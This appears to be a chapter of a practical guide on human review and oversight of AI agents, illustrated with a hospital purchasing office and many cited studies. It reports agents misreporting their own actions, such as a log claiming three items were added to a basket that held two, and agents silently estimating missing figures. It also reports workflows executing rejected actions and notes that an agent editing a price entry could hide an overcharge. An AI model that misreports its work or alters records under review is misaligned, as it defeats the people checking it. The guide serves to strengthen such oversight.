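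*Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores every document whole, with its date and, where known, its author, and chooses among them only when someone asks a question. If the question is about how things stood in June, the system ignores documents dated later. It searches the rest by keyword, author and meaning, and combines the rankings. It then passes the 47 highest-ranked documents and the three most recent of the other matches to a language model, all with their dates.

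They tested it on 73 questions about a fictional organisation with 443 documents written over 18 months. The table gives scores out of 100 with one of the two main answering models. "Ordinary search" cuts documents into passages and retrieves the closest matches.

| Method | Overall | Replaced decisions | Reconstructing the past ("audit replay") | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem++ | 57.6 | 67.7 | 83.0 | 47.2 |
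| Ordinary search | 55.0 | 66.1 | 40.9 | 75.4 |
| Mem0 | 36.9 | 40.8 | 25.1 | 52.8 |
| All documents at once | 17.8 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 8.3 |

The two methods that searched the original text did much better overall than the one that overwrote facts. A model given every document at once did worst, so keeping the text was not enough by itself. Mem++ beat ordinary search by only about two questions out of 73, and its lead shrank to 0.8 points with the other model. It was far better at reconstructing the past but far worse at handling contradictions. Every method scored below 23 on questions about the chain of reasons behind a decision. Searching old documents for reasons evidently works badly, which is a good argument for writing the reason and its links into the entry from the start.

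The experiment didn't test two of the entry's fields, author and status. The test documents had no author labels. Mem++ has an optional step that marks older documents as superseded, but the search ignores those marks and the answering model doesn't see them, so the small effect of turning the step on isn't evidence against a clear status field. When documents conflict, the step also treats the newest one as current, even if it is only a proposal.

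The buyer should mark the $4.10 glove price as replacing the $4.60 price when entering it, since the buyer knows this and can record it in seconds. Otherwise the agent has to choose between the two prices on every glove invoice, and it may choose inconsistently. Choosing between entries only when the record is read suits questions nobody foresaw, such as what the office believed in February. If two buyers disagree and neither has the authority to decide, both entries can stay "proposed", and the agent should escalate any invoice that depends on them.

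### Who may change whose entry

In the study by Lehmann and colleagues, 30 people in 14 teams worked on shared documents for a week with AI agents they set up themselves. Everyone on a team could edit every agent's profile, the text that defined its role, but the agent's creator made 10 of the 11 profile updates. One participant was comfortable using other people's agents but "did not want to update" them.

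People treated the agents' output as common property. In the 13 teams with complete logs, people accepted 136 AI suggestions that answered someone's comment, and a teammate of the commenter accepted 48 of them. People took about two minutes on average to accept suggestions they had asked for and about an hour to accept those a teammate had asked for, partly because members of some teams worked at different times.

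An agent's profile is like the purchasing manager's $50 rule in that one person writes it and it affects everyone's work. If the same habit holds in an office, a buyer who notices a mistake in the rule will probably work around it rather than correct it, even with full permission to edit the text. The habit may be weaker for facts. Participants often said they held back because an agent reflected its creator's style and needs, but a glove price is either right or wrong. The habit may also differ in an office because most participants were students or academics, nearly all knew their teammates, and teams had only a week to settle their customs.

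Errors get fixed fastest when anyone can edit any entry and people are willing to do so. Letting only the author make changes protects entries based on knowledge that others may lack, but an error then stays in place while the author is on holiday. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone propose a replacement and have the author or a named deputy decide whether to accept it. If the entry controls payments, the agent should escalate the affected invoices until one of them decides.

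Agents need a stricter rule. In the writing study, they could comment on the text but not edit it, and most participants preferred to decide for themselves when an agent ran. A purchasing agent should also be able to add entries and propose changes to the buyer's entries, but not make those changes itself. If it could change the price entry to match the supplier's invoice, the two figures would agree and the reviewer would not see the $250 overcharge.

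## Choosing what a person must review, and for how long

The purchasing office's reviewers spend the same 3.6 minutes on every proposal, whether the invoice is for $90 of pens or $40,000 of infusion pumps. This is easy to organise but wastes some of the 60 hours. To use the time better, the office has to decide which of the agent's steps a person must judge, whether to judge them before or after they take effect, and which proposals to spend more time on.

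### Can someone check it, undo it, and afford it?

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the CIVIC-AI workshop, names three properties that determine how much of a task people can hand to an agent. Verifiability is whether a qualified person can inspect the output and recognise a failure. Reversibility is whether someone can correct an error before it does serious harm. Stakes are the consequences if a decision is wrong, late or hard to contest. An agent can do more alone when its work is easy to inspect, its errors are recoverable and the possible damage is limited.

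In the purchasing office, the three questions might give these answers:

| Agent's step | Can a reviewer check it? | Can the office undo it? | Cost of an error | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Yes, in a minute | Yes | Small | A weekly sample |
| Query an overcharge | Yes, against the contract | Mostly, with an apology | Small | Before sending for a new supplier, otherwise afterwards |
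| Pay an invoice | Yes, against the contract and delivery note | Sometimes, after hours of work | Up to the whole payment | Before payment |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Not from the documents alone | Rarely | Possibly every later payment | A person phones the supplier and makes the change |

A person has to review a step that is hard to undo before the agent takes it. If a step is hard to check, an earlier review may not be enough, because a reviewer who can't recognise a failure gives little protection at any point. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a survey in which an AI interviewer rephrases questions and chooses follow-ups. A researcher who sees only the final results can't tell whether the rewording changed the answers, so approving them means little. The researcher should approve the limits on rephrasing beforehand and inspect the questions the interviewer actually asked.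 People should still decide what the survey is for and what its results mean.

The white paper summarises a workshop's discussions, and nobody has tested its rule. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital development agency, describes a similar rule that the company Dayos uses for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The account includes no error rates, so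 it is evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but not that the scheme prevents mistakes.

### Reviewing the plan, the action, the result or a sample

| What the person reviews | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | A misunderstood goal or a forgotten rule | Mistakes in carrying out the plan | A few minutes per task |
| An action, before it happens | A wrong payment, message or deletion | Mistakes in earlier steps that the request doesn't show | Work waits for the reviewer |
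| The finished result | Faults that are visible in the result | Harm that has already happened | Redoing the work |
| A sample | Faults that recur | Most one-off errors | A few hours a week |

Plans are short, and misunderstandings are easiest to fix before the work starts. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent time on plans partly to avoid repairs later. But some judged the finished work by how good the plan had looked, which is safe only if the agent kept to the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports that when an agent's plan was already good, involving users could make both the plan and the result worse. Involving them during execution helped more consistently. Agents have improved since then and probably write good plans more often, so a reviewer should have a specific reason for changing one.

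For a long piece of work, a person can review each important step as the agent takes it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet agent that pauses for review when it changes data or formulas or makes a choice that affects later steps. It groups the minor operations in between into one step. An earlier trial with eight people had shown that pausing too often was tiresome, while combining too many operations made a step hard to check. Sixteen people then compared the new agent with an ordinary one. According to Sabouri and colleagues, the participants found errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed, because a wrong formula is easier to see when it appears than after ten other formulas depend on it.

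They conclude that oversight needs people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them. That may be right for a hospital's annual budget, but it can't be right for 1,000 invoices a week. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that even developers rarely watched an agent work. Most gave their agents small tasks and looked at the results. Whenever a developer asked for a correction, they had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed something else too.

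Irreversible actions usually require approval beforehand. IMDA recommends prior approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice the normal length. A reviewer can decide on database access with a yes or no but usually needs to edit a plan, and the purchasing office can require a written reason for a decision on a high-risk action. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adds a middle option in which the agent acts and notifies someone. This suits the office's routine queries to suppliers, where an apology can repair most mistakes.

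The office can use a random sample to measure how well the agent is doing, but reviewing only a sample stops very few errors. If reviewers picked 100 of the week's 1,000 proposals at random and found 70% of the errors in them, they would catch about three of the 40. Sampling is much better at revealing a recurring fault. If a quarter of the proposals for one supplier were wrong, thorough checks of 17 of them, chosen at random, would find at least one error 99% of the time. At the office's overall error rate of 4%, reviewers would need 113 checks to have the same chance of finding an error.

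Most workplaces will combine these methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching the method to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A few weeks without problems are not enough evidence that a step no longer needs review.

### Pausing, resuming and getting no answer

Approval before an action works only if the software can pause the agent partway through a run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes the usual sequence. When the agent tries to take a protected action, such as cancelling an order, the software holds the action back, records a request for approval, and saves the state of the run, which is everything the agent needs to continue. Once a person approves or rejects the request, perhaps a day later, the software resumes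 the same run from that state. If the agent had to start again, it might propose something different from what the person approved.

AWS says a review request should contain the proposed action, the agent's reasons, the likely effect and the history of the run. IMDA warns against long logs and raw data, which reviewers struggle to decipher. A short request with links to the rest is a reasonable compromise.

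IMDA advises refusing the action if nobody answers the request, and OpenAI gives the same advice for cybersecurity work. AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or using a safe default. For an invoice, the safe default is to wait, but an unpaid supplier may eventually stop delivering gloves. So the office could have the software send an unanswered request to a deputy after one day and to the manager three days before the payment is due.

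The person's decision must also control what happens next, which not all software ensures. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on retail tasks. The models completed 293 of 300 approved actions and never carried out a rejected one. The software around the models was less reliable. Of 59 public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, four went ahead after the person had clicked "Reject". Three of these, including one that published a social media post, never checked the answer. The fourth followed its path for rejections but then recorded the item as approved.

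Faults can also occur after a person approves an action. In tests by Deng and colleagues, CrewAI, a framework for running agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. It saved the approvals but did not put the work back in the queue after certain kinds of pause. In another test, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a minimum balance remained. A second payment then reduced the balance, and the agent made the transfer anyway in all four trials. The tests were designed to stress pauses and changes, and they used workflows whose approval step was easy to interpret, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary use. They do show real faults, though, which a log of decisions would not have revealed.

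The purchasing office can test its system in an afternoon. Someone approves one test invoice, rejects another, and approves a third but changes its agreed price before payment. They then check the payment system, because the approval screen might show the right result in all three cases even if the payment system does not act on it. The third test matters because a reviewer could approve a payment on Tuesday that is due to leave on Thursday, and a buyer could withdraw the $4.10 glove price on Wednesday. The software should check the price again immediately before paying.

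### How many minutes a check is worth

Suppose a proposal contains one error and the reviewer has no idea where. If the reviewer looks steadily, each further minute brings the same chance of finding an error that is still hidden. Let *k* be the average time it takes to find the error. The detection rate after *V* minutes is then

*s*(*V*) = 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*)

This formula comes from the theory of search that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies it to people who check AI drafts. If *k* is 3 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first 3 minutes, 86% within 6 and 95% within 9. The reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before.

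To decide when to stop, let *q* be the share of proposals that are wrong. Let *R* be the minutes needed to repair an error that the reviewer finds, and *c* the minutes needed to deal with one that escapes, whoever spends them. The expected total time for a proposal, apart from the agent's own work, is

*V* + *q* × [*s*(*V*) × *R* + (1 − *s*(*V*)) × *c*]

Another minute of checking costs one minute. If it finds an error, it saves *c* − *R* minutes. At the start, the chance of finding an error is about *q*/*k* per minute, so the expected saving is *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* per minute spent. Checking pays only if this is more than 1, which means that the error rate must be above

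*k*/(*c* − *R*)

Each further minute of checking saves less time than the last, with the saving proportional to exp(−*V*/*k*). The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save only one minute, which happens after *k* × ln(*q*/threshold) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a reviewer in the purchasing office needs 10 minutes to repair a wrong proposal, and the office needs 260 minutes to recover from one that escapes. With *k* at 3 minutes, the threshold is 3/250, or 1.2%. The agent's 4% error rate is well above that, so checking is worthwhile, and the best time per proposal is 3 × ln(4/1.2), or 3.6 minutes. The office's 60 hours are therefore the right amount for these repair and recovery times. If escaped errors take more than 260 minutes to recover from, the office needs more reviewing time.

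### Why a better agent saves time before it improves quality

When a reviewer stops at the best moment, the chance that the proposal still contains an error equals the threshold, which depends on *k*, *c* and *R* but not on how often the agent is wrong. So as long as any checking is worthwhile, a more accurate agent saves reviewers time because they reach the stopping point sooner, but the same number of errors get past them.

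| Agent's error rate | Best checking time per proposal | Review hours a week | Escaped errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5.7 minutes | 95 | 12 |
| 4% | 3.6 minutes | 60 | 12 |
| 2% | 1.5 minutes | 26 | 12 |
| 1.2% | None | 0 | 12 |
| 0.6% | None | 0 | 6 |

If an office kept its 60 hours of checking when the error rate fell to 2%, about six errors would escape instead of 12. Under the model, the extra checking isn't worthwhile, because it would take 34 more hours and save only 25 hours of recovery. A hospital might still choose it, for instance if some errors delay supplies to patients. In that case, 260 minutes was too low a value for *c*, and a higher value would justify the extra checking.

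Making errors quicker to find improves quality more reliably. If displaying the relevant line of the contract beside each invoice halved *k* to 1.5 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.6%. The best checking time would be 2.8 minutes per invoice, or 47 hours a week, and six errors would escape. The office would save time and halve the number of escaped errors without changing the agent.

These results depend on the assumptions that each proposal contains at most one error that matters, that every repair is sound, and that the search formula is correct. Reviewers are also assumed to know the true error rate, to treat the loss from an escaped error as their own, and to decide in advance how long to look.

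Whether the number of escaped errors stays exactly constant depends most on the search formula and on reviewers looking for a fixed time. With other detection curves, Lijo found that the number drifts as the agent improves. If reviewers stop as soon as they find an error, slightly more errors escape when the agent is better. In Lijo's example, with a threshold of 0.85%, the share of outputs with an escaped error rises from 0.60% to 0.84% as the agent's error rate falls from 30% to 2%.

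The search formula may not suit invoices. A glove invoice has only a few figures, and a reviewer who compares all of them with the contract will find nearly every mismatch, so the detection rate could reach 100% in a few minutes. For a shared error, such as the mistyped glove price, the rate stays at zero. In Lijo's own experiment, an AI reviewer checking financial briefs with nine figures each found every planted error when it looked up all nine, so there was no minimum number of errors that escaped.

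The model's assumption that reviewers know the error rate is probably its weakest. If the office's reviewers believe the rate is 2% when it is 4%, they will check for 1.5 minutes and let 24 errors escape each week. They will appear to save about 35 hours of checking, but once the extra errors are counted, the office will be 15 hours worse off. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, such overconfidence either shortens checking and lets more errors through or changes nothing. The model leaves out fading attention, which would make matters worse, and Lijo collected no data on people. The model is useful for comparing ways of spending review time, but it can't predict how many errors a particular office will miss.

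### Dividing the sixty hours

Some invoices are much more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose the office can identify 200 of these, perhaps because the supplier is new, the price changed recently, or the agent mentioned an assumption. Suppose also that they contain 25 of the week's 40 errors, and the other 800 invoices contain 15. Koopman's work also covers how to divide a fixed amount of searching. The searcher should spend longer in places where the target is more likely to be, until every place searched has the same remaining chance of containing it.

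For the office, this means about 8.2 minutes on each riskier invoice and 2.5 on each of the others.

| Division of the 60 hours | Missed among the 200 | Missed among the 800 | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 minutes on every invoice | 7.5 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 8.2 minutes on the 200, 2.5 on the 800 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 8 |
| 18 minutes on the 200, none on the 800 | 0.1 | 15 | 15 |

With the unequal division, the reviewer finds 79% of errors instead of 70% in the same time. If the office were satisfied with 12 escaped errors, it could cut its reviewing from 60 hours to 41 by dividing time the same way. Ignoring the ordinary invoices is worse than treating all invoices alike, because by the tenth minute on a risky invoice, the reviewer would almost certainly find more errors by opening an ordinary one.

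The benefit depends on picking the right 200 invoices. If the office's signs of risk were no better than chance, those invoices would contain only eight of the 40 errors, and the unequal division of time would miss between 14 and 15. The unequal division does better than equal time only if the 200 contain at least 15 errors. Reviewers should therefore check a few ordinary invoices as thoroughly as risky ones, to find out whether the signs still predict errors.

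Review time should also depend on the cost of an error. If two invoices are equally likely to be wrong, but catching an error on one would save ten times as much, the model gives that one about 7 more minutes. The extra time grows with the logarithm of the cost, so even an invoice where an error would be very expensive needs only a few times the usual review time.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, also consider whether the reviewer can correct the error. Their score multiplies an answer's risk by its impact and by how readily a reviewer could correct it, then divides by the cost of review. They tested it on 720 answers to questions about finance and science, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full score both selected almost entirely wrong answers. But a reviewer could have used the available evidence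 to correct about 43 of the answers selected by risk alone, compared with 102 of those selected by the full score.

In the run that Park and colleagues broke down by type of error, the full score never selected an answer for review if it overstated the scope of its evidence, because the score treated such answers as hard to correct. It also left more of the severe errors in circulation. The test gave credit only for corrections, but a real reviewer can also stop a proposal they can't correct. An office reviewing payments should therefore use ease of repair only to choose between proposals with similar risks and costs. Ranking by ease of repair makes more sense for a help desk, where any answer the reviewers don't reach goes out anyway. The experiment was a simulation with planted errors and no human reviewers.

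### When output outruns review

Suppose the agent's output doubles to 2,000 invoices a week with the same error rate, and the reviewers still have 60 hours. They can now spend only 1.8 minutes on each proposal, and their detection rate falls from 70% to 45%. The number of errors doubles to 80, and the reviewers miss 44 of them, nearly four times as many as before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through a similar change. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so the company's total rose by a factor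 of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra work therefore received either a silent approval or no human review. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so these figures are only indirect evidence that people checked less thoroughly. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than similar ones by the same developers.

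Measured quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. Perhaps the AI reviewers made up for the missing human ones, or the agents made fewer mistakes, or much of the earlier human review had found little. The measures could also be too coarse to show any damage. He and colleagues point out that the measures miss many defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code, and rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may find the same change harder.

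Human review is also uneven in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed such projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared in figures weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from around 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

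AI help with reviewing may not remove the difficulty of rising review volume. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but the results don't support the idea that this removes the difficulty. The evidence is a correlation, though, and interviews suggest that people with too much to review may be the ones who turn to AI.

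He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise deciding in advance which work can go ahead without a person, and keeping track of what people no longer read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. Above that limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

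In the purchasing office, 60 hours of review a week is enough for 1,000 proposals at 3.6 minutes each. If the agent produces 1,300 in a week, the manager can pay for 18 more hours of review, hold back the 300 invoices with the latest due dates, or have reviewers check only a sample of the low-value invoices from established suppliers. If the manager does none of these, the reviewers will have to spend less than 2.8 minutes on each proposal, and escaped errors will rise from 12 to about 21 a week.

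## Reviewing an output so that errors are found

In 3.6 minutes, a reviewer in the purchasing office can read an agent's proposal twice, or read it once and open the contract. Opening the contract is usually better, because a careful reading mostly tells the reviewer whether the proposal makes sense, and wrong proposals often make sense too.

### The review in six steps

Suppose the glove supplier sends an invoice for 500 boxes at $4.10 each, plus $60 for delivery. The agent proposes to pay $2,110 and writes, "The unit price matches page 3 of the signed contract." The statement and the page reference are both correct, but the contract price includes delivery, so the hospital would pay $60 too much.

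| Step | What the reviewer does | For this invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate what was asked | Puts the purpose of the task in one sentence, using the original request | Pay what the hospital owes for these gloves, and no more |
| 2. Form an expectation | Notes a rough answer and what a complete output must cover, before opening the proposal | The order was for 500 boxes, so about $2,050; the proposal should cover quantity, price and extra charges |
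| 3. Inspect the output | Looks for differences from the expectation, including anything missing | The total is $60 too high, and the proposal does not mention delivery |
| 4. Inspect how it was made | Looks at the agent's steps, the documents it opened and its assumptions | The agent compared the unit price but never checked the extra charge |
| 5. Compare both with the original sources | Opens the invoice, the contract and the delivery note | The contract price includes delivery, and 500 boxes arrived |
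| 6. Decide | Approves, corrects, rejects or abstains, with a reason | Changes "pay" to "query" because of the $60 |

For an invoice this simple, the first two steps take a few seconds. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure but not all of it, so the order of the steps is based partly on reasoning rather than test results.

### What ordinary reading misses

Journal peer review gives a baseline for how well people find errors in other people's work. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major errors in each of three test papers and sent them to 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%.

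Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer faults than those who did, though some of those who did may have stopped listing faults once they had enough to reject a paper. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported the most commonly noticed fault, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with under 40% of the others.

*The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, who planted eight errors in a paper and found that no reviewer spotted more than five. Reviewers also miss faults that were not planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

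Short training courses barely help reviewers find errors. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), reviewers who had taken a workshop or a self-taught course found about three of nine major errors, while untrained reviewers found about two. This advantage was gone six months later. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, concludes that training may make little or no difference to the quality of reviews. An office will probably gain more by changing what its reviewers look at than by giving them a short course.

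In a similar test, described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The doctors missed two thirds of these on average. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. If the purchasing office's reviewers found only a third of errors, about 27 of the week's 40 wrong proposals would get past them instead of 12.

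The doctors and the peer reviewers detected errors at similar rates, but their tasks were so different that this may be a coincidence. The simulation also had no group of doctors checking drafts by colleagues. Still, people evidently miss most planted errors even when a person wrote the text, so automation bias can't fully explain poor review.

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, the agent doesn't mention the delivery charge, so the reviewer never considers it. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it. For example, the reviewer sees "delivery included" in the contract but approves the payment anyway, assuming that the agent had a reason. A checklist made in advance helps against omission but does little against commission,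 because the reviewer has already seen the evidence. In that case, the reviewer needs to treat the conflict as unresolved until someone explains it.

### The Trace2Flow experiment

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how people review an agent's finished work. It presents Trace2Flow, software that turns the record of a run into a diagram. Each box is a step, and the lines show how data passed between steps. A user can open a box to see the step's inputs and outputs, or run the step again.

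The 20 participants, aged 18 to 32, all used AI agents at least weekly. Each reviewed two or three tasks, for a total of 46 sessions. Every session included the ordinary chat window, with the prompt, a list of completed steps and the final output, and 23 sessions also included the diagram. Each participant worked both with and without the diagram, in varying order. They began by reading a description of the workplace situation.

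All four tasks contained an error. In two, the agent had misread or ignored part of the prompt, and in the other two, the prompt was wrong.

| Task | Error | Correct judgements, chat alone | Correct judgements, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen three job applicants | The agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt swapped the destinations for relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
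| Sort a list of books | The prompt left out the separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews to a sheet | The agent added the old reviews as well | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All tasks | | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The diagram helped most when an error changed the diagram's shape. In the book task, one participant saw lines leading to two sheets and remarked, "There should be a third branch." The diagram helped least in the job-applicant task, because it could show that the agent had read a location but not that the location was fictional. In the customer-review task, most people overlooked a missing connection between two steps even with the diagram.

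Wu and colleagues also watched screen recordings to see what each participant checked.

| What the participant did | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No visible checking | 0 of 3 |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the diagram | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both, without comparing them | 4 of 8 |
| Compared information from different sources | 17 of 23 |

Comparing sources could mean checking the output against the prompt, or rerunning one step and comparing its result with the final sheet. People who looked only at the output tended to check that something was there. One participant counted three applicants and three rows, saw that one row was marked "fit", and assumed the agent had succeeded.

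The gap between 1 of 10 and 17 of 23 is large, but participants chose whether to compare sources. Those who did may have been more careful, or may have started comparing because something already looked wrong. The diagram doesn't explain the gap, which appears both with and without it. With chat alone, people who compared sources were right in 6 of 10 sessions and everyone else in 1 of 13. With the diagram, the figures were 11 of 13 and 4 of 10. To measure how much comparing sources helps, researchers would have to tell a random half of the reviewers to do it.

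The benefit of the diagram is better established, because Wu and colleagues assigned who had it in each session. The size of that benefit is very uncertain, however. Even if all 46 sessions were independent, which they were not, the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 57 percentage points. Every task also contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have scored full marks. The experiment therefore can't show how often the diagram or the comparisons would lead people to reject good work.

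### Before opening the output

A reviewer who has not restated the request in writing may adjust the standard to fit the result. In the first of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people asked a web-browsing agent for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. One participant noticed that it had found only five of the six and called that "probably good enough". Five may well be enough for choosing a dinner, but a list of overdue invoices with one missing is wrong. Changing the standard is sometimes sensible, because people learn what they want by seeing results. A reviewer who has a written restatement to compare with the result makes that change deliberately.

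The reviewer should restate the original request rather than the prompt. In the news task, the agent sent each group of articles where the prompt specified, so a reviewer who compared the output only with the prompt would have found no mismatch.

Forming an expectation before reading an output guards against anchoring, as when a buyer writes an estimate before opening the agent's draft. It also helps reviewers notice missing content, which is very hard to see. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together they caught 93, and the other seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information. People probably have the same difficulty, since a deletion leaves no wrong sentence to notice. A reviewer who has written "quantity, price, extra charges" beforehand can see that a proposal covers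 only two of the three.

A rough expectation is enough. If forming it takes as long as doing the task, the office gains little from the agent. For a long report, the reviewer can write down the two or three conclusions that would surprise them most and the topics the report must cover.

### Looking at how the agent worked

The record of an agent's steps often contains evidence of an error that the final answer doesn't show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of the failed runs it examined, something earlier in the run contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. A reviewer who reads the record may therefore find such evidence, for example a search that returned no result or a document with a different figure.

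The same study examined 44 runs in which a checking step had wrongly approved the work. The original fault was a wrong decision or a fabrication in 16 runs each, a garbled handover between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. Each fault needs a different check. For example, a reviewer would compare a fabricated delivery date with the delivery note, but would raise a defective brief with the manager who wrote it. The wrong belief had often entered the record well before the step people identified as the decisive mistake, so a reviewer should trace a wrong figure back to its first appearance.

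But reading the steps can make a wrong answer more convincing. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge finished answers using three kinds of summary.

| Summary of the agent's work | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the main steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short explanation linked to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements met and assumptions made | 65% | 100% |

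People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The ranking is tentative, because each kind of summary came with different questions. The list of requirements and assumptions also took the longest to use, about nine minutes for each wrong answer. In a third study, 12 people used a new display built around that list. They found errors faster than with the ordinary display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

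In this study a flowchart came last, whereas in the Trace2Flow experiment a diagram more than doubled the number of correct judgements. These results can be reconciled, since the studies made different comparisons and involved different kinds of error. Wu and colleagues compared a diagram with no diagram, and in several of their tasks the error was a missing or misdirected step. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared a simplified flowchart with other summaries, on questions where the agent could take sensible steps and still reach a wrong fact. In the purchasing office, a diagram could reveal that the agent never opened the delivery note, but not that the agent had misread it.

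The list of assumptions deserves attention first. In the first browser study, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of 12 attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. A line reading "Youth price estimated" near the top of the answer would have been hard to miss. The office can require the agent to begin each proposal with what it assumed and what it could not find.

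An agent's account of its own actions also needs checking. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) classifies failures in which an agent claims to have taken an action that the evidence contradicts or that was never possible. In one of the browser tasks, the agent's log showed that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two. If an agent reports that it has queried an invoice, the reviewer should look for the query in the sent messages folder.

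### Signs that look like proof

Reviewers can easily overrate fluent text. A colleague's confused writing often reflects confused thinking, so readers learn to use style as a clue, but a language model writes just as smoothly when its facts are wrong. Sarah Preum, a computer scientist quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), found that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". Her team compared AI-drafted replies with real ones and studied 146,000 patient-doctor conversations. They report that doctors may spend longer editing the drafts than writing their own.

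A reviewer can confirm that a cited page exists and supports the sentence, and still approve a wrong proposal, as with the contract price and the delivery charge. In the study of summaries, some people accepted wrong answers because they saw evidence displayed, though they did not always open all of it. One participant complained that readers who follow an agent's citations retrace the agent's path and never consult other sources. The reviewer should therefore start from the contract and read around the cited line, or open one relevant document that the agent did not cite.

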